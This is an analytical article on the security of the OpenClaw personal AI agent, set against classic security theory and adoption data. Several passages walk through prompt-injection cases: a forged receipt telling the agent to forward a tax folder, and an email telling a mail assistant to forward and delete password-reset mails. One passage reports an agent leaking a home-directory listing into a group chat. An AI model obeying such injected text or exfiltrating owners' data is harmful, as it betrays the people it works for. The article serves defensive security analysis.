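# Security trade-offs of easy interfaces, system permissions and open skill stores in AI agents

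## How a chat-run agent with full system access works

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can open files, run commands, operate a web browser or send messages, then use the results to decide what to do next. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that users direct from chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It runs on their computer with the permissions of their user account, and they can extend it with add-ons from ClawHub, a public store where almost anyone can publish.

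*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight agent platforms, argues that easy interfaces, system permissions and open skill stores made agents usable by people without technical training but also caused OpenClaw's worst security problems. Testing this claim requires knowing what the software does with a request and who or what must be trustworthy at each step.

A program's privileges are what it may read, change or run on a computer or in an online account. Security engineers' standard advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. One way to do this is to run the program in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and accounts it can reach. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, but an agent running outside it can access roughly whatever the person who installed the agent can.

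OpenClaw began as Warelay, a much smaller command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded the software company PSPDFKit, published it on 24 November 2025. The developer Simon Willison (2026) extracted the later names from dated revisions of the project's front page: CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot (at first in capitals) on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Li and colleagues mistakenly give Clawdbot as the original name. They date the last change to 29 January, probably because of time zones, since the revision is timed at 03:15 in Central Europe, when it was still the evening of the 29th in America. According to OpenClaw's own history, which also gives 30 January, the project dropped the name Clawdbot because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark concern. Steinberger took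 a job at OpenAI in February, and a foundation was to look after the project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, and Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, traces it to a push for simpler installation and a better browser app.

### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a shop has emailed a receipt for a new printer, and the buyer asks the agent over WhatsApp to file it with the year's expenses. The project advertises similar errands. In one of Rudolph's examples, the user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the answer and sends it to him.

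The message goes first to the gateway, a daemon (a program that runs continuously in the background) that receives messages and passes them to the model and its tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which holds all the chat connections. Control programs such as the Mac app also connect to the gateway, by default only from the same machine. The gateway logs in to WhatsApp much as a browser does, through the linked session described in OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* guide. Messages therefore arrive through WhatsApp's servers, and the computer does not need to accept direct connections from the internet. Running an agent by chat does not in itself create an exposed instance, which is an installed agent whose control interface anyone can reach from the public internet. Li and colleagues trace exposed instances to faulty container settings, installation on cloud servers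 and users who open the interface on purpose.

This step depends on the sender being trustworthy. For direct messages, OpenClaw uses pairing by default. A stranger who writes to the agent gets a code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message until the owner approves the sender. Pairing checks only the account, so it doesn't stop a thief with the owner's unlocked phone or an approved friend who asks for something the owner would never have allowed. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the owner has delegated to it, and that the project supports a shared gateway only for people who already trust one another.

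Once the sender is approved, OpenClaw assembles the text for the model. This includes the new message, the earlier conversation, a list of add-ons and the contents of two memory files, one for the agent's character and guidelines and one for knowledge it has accumulated. By default, all direct chats share one main session, regardless of sender, while each group chat has its own. The model may be a commercial one, such as Claude or Gemini, or one that runs on the user's machine. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, single out this assembly step as a point where untrusted content and old stored text can influence what the agent does next.

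The add-ons, called skills, are folders that consist mainly of written instructions for the model on how to do a task, kept in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes include scripts. A bookkeeping skill might contain instructions to name each receipt by date and shop, save it under the right year and add a line to a spreadsheet. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the program first drops any skill that does not suit the machine, for instance because it needs software that is missing. It then gives the model a short list of the remaining skills, with their names, descriptions and locations, and the model can open the full file of the one it needs.

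An owner who runs a skill relies on its author. The model receives the author's instructions along with the owner's, and during the run OpenClaw passes any password or key in the skill's settings to the process on the host computer, outside the sandbox. OpenClaw normally installs skills from the store in the workspace folder and gives workspace skills precedence over built-in ones, so a downloaded skill replaces a built-in skill with the same name. OpenClaw advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This advice is sound, but it is hard to follow for the people the chat interface attracts.

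Li and colleagues report that early in 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account. OpenClaw has since added security scan results to each skill's page, where users can see them before installing. Such scans need to detect both malicious skills, which are published to do harm, and vulnerable skills, which have a flaw or risky pattern that others could exploit, whatever the author intended.

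After reading the skill's instructions, the model searches the owner's email for the receipt. The receipt comes from outside, so it may carry a prompt injection, which is text in a message, page or file that a model follows as if it were its user's instruction. A forged receipt could include an instruction to forward the tax folder to some address. Li and colleagues find no formal separation in OpenClaw between instructions and data. They use "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that has access to private data, takes in outside content and can act on outside services, and they argue that a prompt injection in such an agent is effectively a way to bypass authorisation.

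To file the receipt, the model then requests a command, which runs with the full privileges of the owner's account. The command can read or delete anything the owner can, not just the expenses folder. The model reads the result and may request another command. Li and colleagues found no limit on the number of rounds in the default configuration. The owner is therefore trusting the model's judgment over a chain of actions, any of which may be based on text that a stranger wrote.

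An approval prompt asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The settings in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* let an owner forbid commands on the host altogether, allow only those on a list, have the agent ask about the rest, send doubtful ones to an automatic reviewer first, or let everything run. When a prompt is used, the approval covers a particular command in a particular folder, and OpenClaw refuses to run the command if the script behind it changes before it runs. But the project offers approvals as a guard against accidents, and an approved command can still change any file that the account can change.

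For a single trusted owner, though, the default is to let everything run. In May 2026 OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed this as the normal behaviour on the host, under the name YOLO, and OpenClaw's trust model defends it as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Li and colleagues, who examined the March 2026 version, write instead that the developers designed OpenClaw for approval of each action. Citing an assessment by Microsoft, they add that most users switch to "allow always" for convenience. The default may have changed between March and May. If it did not, the developers had already chosen convenience before users changed any setting. Some of the risk that Li and colleagues ascribe to the architecture may then come from a default, which is much easier to change than chat control or system access is to give up.

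Finally, the gateway replies through the linked WhatsApp session that the receipt is filed. The reply need not show which command ran or what else it touched, so the owner has to trust the model's account of its own work. OpenClaw also keeps transcripts and session state. Jin and colleagues point out that errors, injected text or sensitive details can survive in these records and affect later conversations. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway.

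### The claim and its parts

Li and colleagues attribute both OpenClaw's growth and its problems to three factors: an interface that lets people install and direct the agent without technical skill, a daemon with system-level access, and a skill store without gatekeepers. The design choices that made the software accessible, they write, "are precisely the choices that created its most serious vulnerabilities". They regard the vulnerabilities as largely predictable from the design, with coding errors a lesser cause.

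This is a causal claim, and the paper's method does not quite support it. ASTELD classifies each platform on six axes, such as security posture and place of deployment, using documentation, repositories and published reports. Li and colleagues state that they do not claim the relationships they observe are causal. They find that security tends to be weaker in products that run on the user's own device, but OpenClaw is the only one of the eight platforms in that class, so that end of the trend rests on a single case. Where a program runs is also a poor measure of how easy it is to use. The claim may still be true, but it needs support from other evidence.

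The timing is also a problem. Li and colleagues date the skill system to the final renaming at the end of January, just as the project took off. But OpenClaw's *Skills* (2026) described the system on 9 January, under the Clawdbot name, and by the time OpenClaw announced its final name, it already had more than 100,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub use to mark projects they like. Chat control and command execution were older still, and Li and colleagues themselves say the project drew only modest attention in its first two months. The features may well explain why people wanted the software, but something else must help explain why they all arrived in the same few weeks.

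Without tools or a skill store, an agent with a chat interface is just a chatbot on WhatsApp. It might attract many users, including some who could not judge a security setting, but an attacker who fooled it would get only bad text and perhaps the contents of the conversation. Li and colleagues observe that prompt injection achieves little in systems without access to outside tools.

An agent with system access but no chat app or skill store is something like a programmer's command-line agent. Injected instructions and plain mistakes can already make such an agent do damage, so system access seems the most likely of the three features to be enough for serious harm by itself. It also makes the agent useful, since even filing a receipt requires access to files. Li and colleagues tend to treat the single process that handles everything and the wide permissions of that process as one feature,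 but they are separate. The same process could run under a restricted account and remain just as easy to talk to.

An open store lets strangers supply instructions that the model reads. The potential harm depends on what the model can do with them. A hostile skill can mislead the user of a chatbot without tools, but in OpenClaw it can also run commands. The store plausibly helps adoption because it spares users from writing skills themselves, although they can also copy skill folders from elsewhere. If the harm comes mainly from the combination of features, removing any one of them should prevent much of it. If it comes mainly from system access, closing the store would block one route of attack and leave the others open.

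Products with only some of the features allow a rough check. Of these, Li and colleagues place Hermes nearest to OpenClaw. Like OpenClaw, it is a personal agent that runs as a single long-running process and keeps its memory between sessions. However, it normally runs on a server that the user manages, and it can run terminal commands inside containers, which are a form of sandbox. It finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services, whereas OpenClaw relies on a store.

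The other useful comparison is n8n, a workflow automation tool that predates AI agents. Its users draw a chain of steps on a canvas, mostly from ready-made connectors, and any model in the chain acts within limits the user set beforehand. It also has the controls that large organisations expect, such as role-based permissions and audit logs. Hermes is still a personal assistant but differs in its access and source of tools, while n8n is easy to use in a different way and has much tighter limits. Because both differ in more than one feature, a better security record for either would fit the claim but would not show which difference was responsible.

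### Exposure, vulnerability, compromise and loss

Exposure means that an attacker can reach the agent or its owner, for example through a control interface open to the internet or a malicious skill in the store. A vulnerability is a flaw that the attacker could use. Compromise means that an attacker has used a vulnerability or tricked the agent, and that the agent or the computer has acted on the attacker's behalf. Loss is the resulting harm to the owner, such as stolen passwords, missing money, deleted files or leaked private messages.

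The number of agents exposed to the internet can be much larger than the number open to attack. Li and colleagues cite public reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances facing the internet, of which more than 15,000, or about 3 percent, had known flaws that let an outsider run commands. Neither figure measures how many were broken into. Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenClaw reports that on 3 December 2025 its agent listed the entire contents of its owner's home directory and shared the result in a group chat. The project's account mentions no software flaw or intruder.

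Different kinds of evidence measure different things. Code audits count vulnerabilities, as do advisories, which are published notices of security flaws. Many of these flaws also receive a public CVE number. Internet scans count exposed instances and may estimate how many run a vulnerable version. An audit of ClawHub shows what skills were available, which can differ greatly from what people installed. Laboratory attacks show that compromise is possible and how often it succeeds under the testers' conditions. Evidence of compromise and loss among real users has to come mostly from incident reports, which depend on someone noticing the incident and being willing to disclose it.

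Researchers and developers don't always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Li and colleagues include prompt injection as a category in their list of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities. The OpenClaw project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. If a line in the emailed receipt caused the agent to send the tax folder to a stranger, the owner would have suffered a compromise and a loss, but the project might not count it as a vulnerability.

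## What security theory and earlier software predict

Computer scientists worked out most of the relevant arguments decades before language-model agents existed. Those arguments only partly support the claim by Li and colleagues that the choices that made OpenClaw accessible also made it insecure. The classic papers warn against giving programs more authority than their task needs and against running strangers' code with one's own permissions. They put little blame on ease of use, and some count it as part of security.

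### Principles from 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still cite. The best known is least privilege. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. The reason is that a design mistake in such a system usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a system that allows access by default goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

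OpenClaw's defaults apply this principle to people, through pairing, but not to commands on the host. This is probably because pairing requires the owner to give only one approval per correspondent, while equally strict rules for commands would require far more approvals, since a single errand can involve several commands.

Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for psychological acceptability, meaning that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly out of habit and should match their idea of what they are protecting. By this standard, a safeguard that only an engineer can configure is a bad one, so an interface that lets a layperson run an agent does not in itself depart from the theory. But somebody has to specify the agent's permissions. A person who cannot tell a harmless command from a dangerous one cannot set permissions command by command, and a developer who wants such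 people as users is under some pressure to grant every permission in advance.

Least privilege also assumes a known task. A program that prints documents does nearly the same job every day, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. Nobody can write such a list for a personal assistant, because tomorrow's request may be anything. The smallest sufficient set would be nearly all the permissions its owner has. Applying the principle then means setting permissions separately for each request, which is much harder.

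### The confused deputy

Every permission a program holds may be justified, and the program can still do damage if someone else can influence how it uses them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, which he calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was kept in a system directory. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

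Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to want their output there. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. A list of forbidden names would have needed revision whenever an engineer added another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

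Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its caller and its own licence. The compiler had no way to state which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all authorities concerned files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to an object. A user who wants the debugging output in a particular file gives the compiler a capability for that file. The capability both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

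A personal agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Someone who sends a forged receipt cannot open the owner's tax folder, but the agent can, and the operating system checks only the agent's rights. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, draws the same parallel and recommends capabilities for agents.

The confused deputy problem applies to AI agents more directly than its proposed remedy, capabilities. Tymshare's compiler could identify which file name came from the user, but an agent's model receives the owner's request and the text of a receipt as one sequence of words. If the model holds capabilities for both the expenses folder and the tax folder, an injected sentence may cause it to use the wrong one, and the operating system will allow the access because the capability is valid.

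Capabilities help if the run that files the receipt can access only the receipt and the expenses folder, because injected text can then cause harm only inside that folder. But when a person types "file this with the year's expenses" into WhatsApp, the model will normally have to turn that request into the short list of what the run can access. If the model draws up the list before it reads the receipt, the forger cannot influence it.

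Hardy briefly mentions a related problem that fits the skill store better than the confused deputy does. Running a program gives it the user's authority, which is what a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, exploits. A malicious skill does not have to confuse anything, because the owner installed it and its instructions arrive by the route the designers intended. The story of the compiler's extra permission also applies to agents. Connecting a bank account to an agent can make a previously harmless skill dangerous, even though the skill itself has not changed.

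### Splitting a program by privilege

Hardy wanted to build the operating system on capabilities. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, kept the existing operating system and divided the program instead. They worked on OpenSSH, free software for logging in to a computer over a network. The part that accepts connections needs the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on a Unix machine, so an attacker could gain those powers by exploiting a single bug there.

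In their version, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process for each connection. The child has no privileges, and its view of the file system is limited to an empty directory. It handles all data from the network and sends the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation, such as a password check. The monitor accepts a small set of requests, each only at the right stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. It also withholds secrets from the child. For instance, it keeps the machine's private key, signs what the child submits and returns the signature.

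About two thirds of the code (17,589 lines, against 8,391) then ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues infer that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra powers, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known bugs is more persuasive, because the design would have contained all five that they discuss, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Users would hardly have noticed the change, since a login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. A program can evidently lose most of its excess privilege without disrupting its users, which counts against any general rule that more security means less convenience.

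After the login, though, the child process takes on the user's identity and can reach all of the user's files. Provos and colleagues accept this because a logged-in user may run any command anyway. Their boundary protects the machine and its other users, but not the user's own documents when a program misbehaves while running as the user. Those documents are what the owner of a personal agent stands to lose. Running OpenClaw under an ordinary account instead of the superuser's gives roughly the protection that OpenSSH gained, but the forged receipt would still work.

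To apply OpenSSH's privilege separation to an agent, a developer would have to divide the agent into parts with different permissions inside the owner's account. One part would read strangers' mail but be unable to send or run anything, and a small monitor would carry out actions on request. OpenSSH's monitor is safe largely because it answers only a few precisely defined requests. An agent's monitor could accept "Move this attachment to the expenses folder" as such a request, but not "Run this command", because it would first have to determine what an arbitrary command does.

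### The lethal trifecta in a mail assistant

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger in terms users can apply without knowing anything about operating systems. The trifecta, which Li and colleagues took up, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison argues that an attacker who can put text in front of an agent with all three can easily trick it into sending out the private data, because language models cannot reliably rank instructions by their source.

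Suppose a mail assistant can read, send and delete messages. An attacker requests a password reset for the owner's account at an online shop, and the shop emails the owner a reset link. The attacker also emails the owner a message telling the assistant to forward all password-reset mails to the attacker's address and then delete them from the inbox. Willison gives a nearly identical message as an example. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads both messages. If it follows the attacker's instructions, the attacker gets the link and takes over the account, and the owner finds nothing odd in the inbox.

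The owner can keep private data away from the assistant by giving it its own email address, which receives only newsletters and public notices. Password reset links never arrive there, so the assistant has nothing worth stealing. But the owner can no longer ask it when the dentist's appointment is or what the landlord agreed to in March, and injected text could still make it send spam.

Removing the untrusted content limits the assistant to text that the owner wrote or vouched for, so the attacker's message never reaches the model. The assistant could still search sent mail and old notes and write to anyone, but it could not deal with new messages from strangers, which is much of the reason for having a mail assistant. A list of approved senders is a compromise, but hostile messages can still get through, because a friend may forward one or lose control of an account.

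An assistant that cannot send data out may read both the reset link and the attacker's instructions, but it cannot deliver the link. The owner keeps summaries, searches and filing but loses automatic replies, bookings and unsubscribing. Willison points out that stolen text can also leave through a request to a website, an image that the program loads or a link that the user clicks, so disabling the send function is not enough. Even with all these routes closed, the assistant might delete the reset mail or add a false sentence to the summary. The trifecta does not cover such misuse because it describes only data theft.

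The last of these sacrifices seems the easiest for most owners to accept, and vendors have tended to choose it. Willison lists 14 products in which this kind of data theft had worked between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. He lists exploits and does not count victims. Still, services such as Bard and Slack did not run with the full permissions of an account on the user's computer, so data theft does not require OpenClaw's particular combination of features.

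A vendor cannot block the route by which data leaves when someone else has combined the tools. Willison worries most about people who mix tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol, and the same concern applies to ClawHub. A skill that reads mail and another that fetches web pages are each harmless alone, but together they complete the trifecta. The easy interface and the open store matter here because they let someone assemble this combination without realizing it. But an agent that can run commands can complete the trifecta without any skills. A command can read private files and contact a server, so system access supplies two of the three elements, and the first hostile email supplies the third.

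Willison is skeptical of products that filter out malicious text. He says they tend to claim to stop about 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose email is blocked can send another. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and a good mail service might block the sender after the first few. Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta altogether. This is sound safety advice, but it also rules out most of what people want from a personal agent.

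### Permission through the user's own act

All of these remedies take something away from the program or its owner, but another tradition holds that a good design need not. *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (Yee, 2002) treats security as a matter of interaction design, and *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) argues that designers can avoid conflicts between security and usability if they consider both from the start. Part of the method is to infer authorisation from what the user selects. A person who picks a photograph in an "Open file" window has also shown that the program may read it, so a further question would only annoy them. This is close to the capability in Hardy's story, seen from the user's side.

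In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues built the idea into a prototype operating system. They objected to both usual ways of granting permissions on phones. Android requested all permissions at installation and then gave the app permanent access. iOS showed a prompt at first use, often just after the user had requested the same thing, and such prompts teach people to ignore them.

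In their alternative, the system controls the button. An app that wants photographs reserves a place on the screen for a camera button, which the system draws and prevents the app from altering or covering. The system also keeps the button inactive until it has been in full view for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app cannot make it appear under a finger that is already moving. A genuine press gives the app one photograph. A maps app can get the user's location until the user ends the session, and a backup program can get access on a schedule. The app gets only the access it needs, and the user does nothing extra because the press that takes the picture also grants the permission.

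The design also fits what people already assume. Roesner and colleagues surveyed 186 people, 154 of them men, about apps that used the camera, the phone's location or text messages. On average, most thought an app could not use these before they pressed the relevant button, and a larger majority thought it should not be able to. Android allowed such access at the time. These users expected least privilege, and a system that worked as they expected would have met Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of psychological acceptability.

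Roesner and colleagues acknowledge one of the weak points in this approach. A dishonest game could use location buttons as the circles in noughts and crosses, so that each move revealed the player's location. They argue that prompts are open to similar tricks, and that a developer who uses such tricks shows explicit malice and risks legal action.

### How much access phone apps needed

To find out how many apps could work with such a system, Roesner and colleagues examined the 50 most popular paid and 50 most popular free Android apps as of 3 November 2011. They searched each app's menus for functions that used its permissions and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and text messages. In 62 percent of these, the app needed access only once or for one session, directly after something the user did. Scheduled access would have been enough for another 8 percent, and 8 percent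 required permanent access. A further 8 percent were unrelated to the app's main purpose (advertising, for example), and the researchers could not establish the need for access in the remaining 14 percent.

Of the 100 apps, 91 needed only access tied to the user's actions. With scheduled access and a change in how apps display information from other apps, only five would have needed permanent access to any resource. Android gave all 100 permanent access to every resource they requested. The sample is old and small and excludes unpopular apps, and the people who classified the apps were also proposing the alternative. Even so, the gap is large enough that it would remain if a fair number of apps had been misclassified.

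Most of this excess came from the platform rather than from developers, because Android offered no narrower permission. Developers added to it, since earlier studies cited by Roesner and colleagues indicated that many apps requested more permissions than they used. Outbreaks of Android malware suggested that people installed such apps anyway. If agents resemble phones in this respect, we should expect much unnecessary access even where nobody means harm, especially where the platform makes access all-or-nothing.

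The same researchers also collected 631 publicly known flaws in Chrome and Firefox and picked out 70 that concerned access to the user's data and devices. By their own assessment, user-driven access control would remove 61 of the 70 by design. But it would remove only one of the eight flaws in the category where harmful content passes from one program to another when the user moves it, for instance by copying and pasting. Roesner and colleagues had deliberately set malicious content aside as a separate problem. This category is also the closest to prompt injection, the attack that matters most for agents, so the overall total is little evidence of how well the approach would prevent that attack.

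### "Sort out my inbox"

A chat message is also a user action, so perhaps it can grant permission as a button does. Roesner and colleagues allowed for spoken commands, so that the system could recognise "Take a picture" and pass one photograph to the app in use. Some requests to an agent are nearly as specific. "File the printer receipt with this year's expenses" refers to one message and one folder, so a system could reasonably infer permission to read the message and write to the folder.

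"Sort out my inbox" specifies the inbox but not what the agent may do there. The owner has plainly allowed the agent to read the messages and probably to move them between folders. It is unclear whether the agent may also delete the newsletters, tell the landlord that Thursday suits or pay an overdue invoice. Some owners would find questions about these actions tiresome, while others would be horrified if the agent acted without asking. Unlike with the receipt, the agent can't decide on its actions before it reads the mail, because the mail determines what needs doing. Strangers who send mail can therefore influence how the agent uses the owner's permission.

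The principle can still help here. A cautious system could treat the request as permission to read and sort mail, and prepare drafts of anything that leaves the mailbox. The owner would then see the reply to the landlord, with its recipient and full text, and press a button to send it. As with the camera, pressing the button would identify and authorize a single action, in this case sending that message. In Willison's terms, the owner would again control the way out. The drawback is that the owner has to be present, which is what people want to avoid when they delegate an inbox.

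An owner with 40 drafts waiting will also want a button that sends them all. Roesner and colleagues faced a similar problem with apps that needed several resources at once, such as the camera and the location. They let a single press grant certain predefined combinations but not arbitrary ones, since an app could otherwise have bundled every resource into one request. The restriction affected few apps, because only 5 percent of those in their survey used any combination. But an agent's errands mostly require combinations, few of which are known in advance.

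A confirmation also does little to protect the owner unless they can trust what is on the screen. The app cannot tamper with the camera button. But if the model writes "Shall I send your reply to the landlord?" in a chat window, the injected text may have influenced the question as well as the action, and the owner's "yes" approves something they have not seen. Software outside the model's control would have to show the actual recipient and text. A developer whose agent runs in another company's chat app has fairly limited ways to do this.

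The case is weakest for standing orders such as "sort it out every morning", because there is no new user action to attach a permission to. Roesner and colleagues proposed schedules for this, and a later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, likewise recommended authorising background use separately from interactive use. People find background access hard to judge, though. When Roesner and colleagues described an app that answered missed calls by text message, 62 percent of participants wrongly believed that it could send messages only after a missed call.

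The argument made by Yee and by Roesner and colleagues holds for requests that name both a thing and an action, but it weakens as the owner leaves more to the agent's judgment. This affects Li and colleagues' claim because chat-run agents combine broad delegation with an easy interface, and the two affect risk differently. A request such as "sort out my inbox" is risky because of how much it delegates, and it would be no safer if typed into a programmer's terminal. The chat app matters because it encourages more people to delegate in this way, including many who could not say what they had permitted.

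### Where the comparison with phones breaks down

Roesner and colleagues note that traditional desktop systems give a program unrestricted access to the user's resources as soon as the user installs it. OpenClaw's full access to the account follows this old desktop norm, which phones and browsers had moved away from. People lived with the norm for decades, but it is a bigger problem with agents, partly because an agent takes directions from what it reads, which makes the same access more useful to an attacker. A photo editor, by contrast, does roughly what its developer wrote, whatever the photograph shows. Macros, small programs inside office documents, were a notorious exception among older software and caused trouble for much the same reason as agents do.

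This also makes excess permissions harder to measure. Researchers could open an app's menus and establish what it used the camera for. A general-purpose agent has no such menu, and the permissions it needs can be determined definitively only for a particular request. Counting unused permissions would make almost any agent look over-privileged on a day when it had little to do, even though it might need most of them when it had more work.

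Phones also keep apps apart. A malicious torch app gets only the permissions the user gave it and cannot use those of the banking app. OpenClaw's skills all work through one model with the same access, so a weather skill and a bookkeeping skill can do equal damage. A bad skill should therefore do more harm per installation than a bad phone app, though the theory does not predict how many bad skills there are.

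Inspection before publication also reveals less about a skill than about a phone app. A reviewer who examines an app can learn roughly how it will behave on every phone. But the model that follows a skill also reads its owner's mail, so the same skill may work well for one owner and leak another's files, depending on who has written to them that day.

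## Adoption data and comparisons between platforms

The claim that chat control, system access and an open store brought OpenClaw its users needs its own evidence, because a feature can make software dangerous without being the reason people chose it. One test is to compare OpenClaw with platforms that lack some of these features. Li and colleagues' classification of eight agent platforms provides much of the data for this comparison.

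### Eight platforms on six axes

ASTELD has four axes besides security posture and place of deployment. Architecture is how the software is built, for instance as one long-running process or as a programming library. Tool integration is how the agent gets its tools. Execution is how the work proceeds, for instance with one agent acting in a loop or several exchanging messages. Level of autonomy ranges from a tool that waits for every instruction to an agent that works without oversight.

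On each axis, Li and colleagues gave each platform the category that fits its default or most typical use, or a range where common set-ups differ. Their security scale has four classes. "Minimal" platforms rely on the operating system. "Reactive" ones rely on approval prompts, lists of allowed commands and patches after the fact. "Framework-level" ones can limit individual tools and sandbox code, and "enterprise-grade" ones have role-based permissions, single sign-on and audit logs. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. Their classification of OpenClaw as reactive is debatable, since it offers a sandbox.

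| Platform | Main use | Security | Where it runs | Source of tools | GitHub stars, late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | Reactive | User's own device | Marketplace | 360,000+ |
| AutoGPT | Autonomous research, with a visual editor | Reactive | User's server | Marketplace | 180,000+ |
| n8n | Visual workflow automation | Enterprise-grade | User's server or vendor's cloud | Ready-made connectors | 180,000+ |
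| Dify | Visual building of AI apps | Enterprise-grade | User's server or vendor's cloud | Model Context Protocol | 130,000+ |
| Hermes | Personal assistant | Framework-level | User's server | Model Context Protocol | 117,000+ |
| CrewAI | Programming teams of agents | Framework-level | Inside the developer's program | Model Context Protocol | 50,000+ |
| AutoGen / Microsoft Agent Framework | Programming teams of agents | Framework-level | Inside the developer's program | Ready-made connectors | 50,000+ |
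| LangGraph | Programming multi-step workflows | Framework-level | Vendor's cloud or inside the developer's program | Model Context Protocol | 30,000+ |

Li and colleagues plot security against deployment and call the result a "security-accessibility diagonal", but none of their six axes measures how easy a platform is to install or direct. AutoGPT is an exception to the trend, since it runs on a server but has only reactive security. No platform combines local use with enterprise-grade protection. This may also partly reflect how the top security class is defined. Someone working alone on a laptop has little use for single sign-on or role-based permissions, and neither would stop a model from acting on a forged receipt.

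n8n and Dify count against the idea that easy software must have weak security. Li and colleagues recommend both to people who want to build agents without writing code, and they put both in the highest security class. Both also have far more stars than the three platforms for programmers.

The three platforms that require code have 30,000 to 50,000 stars each, the three with visual editors have 130,000 to 180,000 each, and the two personal assistants have 117,000 and 360,000. Stars therefore correlate more closely with ease of use than with weak security, which supports the part of the claim about the interface.

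The support is modest, though, partly because the platforms differ in age, and AutoGPT has had since March 2023 to accumulate stars. The same eight rows are also consistent with an explanation based on marketplaces, because OpenClaw and AutoGPT are the only two platforms with a marketplace and the only two with reactive security.

### What the derivatives kept

Copies and rewrites of OpenClaw offer a closer comparison, because their developers started from the same product and could drop whatever they thought users didn't need. Li and colleagues count more than 50 such projects within three months and list eleven of them. The four most popular, Nanobot, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and NanoClaw, were written from scratch but kept the basic idea of the assistant. All four appeared between 31 January and 13 February, and by late April they had about 124,500 stars in total.

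According to Li and colleagues, most changes concerned security, execution and deployment, and no derivative replaced the marketplace with a standard protocol or a set of connectors. They infer that developers did not see the marketplace as the main constraint, despite its malicious skills.

The eleven listed projects fit this account poorly. Li and colleagues record three changes of security class among them, but also three of architecture, two of execution and only one of deployment. They write that all four enterprise versions moved towards stronger security and different deployment, but they record such a move for only one, ClawPro, from the Chinese company Tencent. For the other three, they mention WeChat, Chinese model providers and the Chinese market. One of the security upgrades, ZeroClaw's, relies on memory safety, which prevents a class of programming errors but not prompt injection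 or excess privilege.

Developers kept the store, but this is also weak evidence that users wanted it. A derivative that can read OpenClaw's skills gets tens of thousands of add-ons that other people wrote, so its developer has a reason to stay compatible even if few users install any.

NanoClaw is a more informative comparison because it gives agents less access. It runs each agent in a container, where the agent can reach only the resources its owner has explicitly made available. NanoClaw had about 28,000 stars, less than 8 percent of OpenClaw's total but close to LangGraph's, so some people evidently want a personal agent with tighter limits. It is harder to tell how many OpenClaw users would have accepted those limits, because OpenClaw launched earlier and got more publicity.

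### Stars, downloads and users

Starring a project takes one click and does not require installing it. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had 250,829 stars on 3 March, when it passed React, a widely used library for building web pages. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 370,000 by August, and Indexator, a site that rates AI products, showed 392,000 after the release of version 2.0. Most of this interest came within a few weeks, and the total grew by less than a tenth between late April and the autumn.

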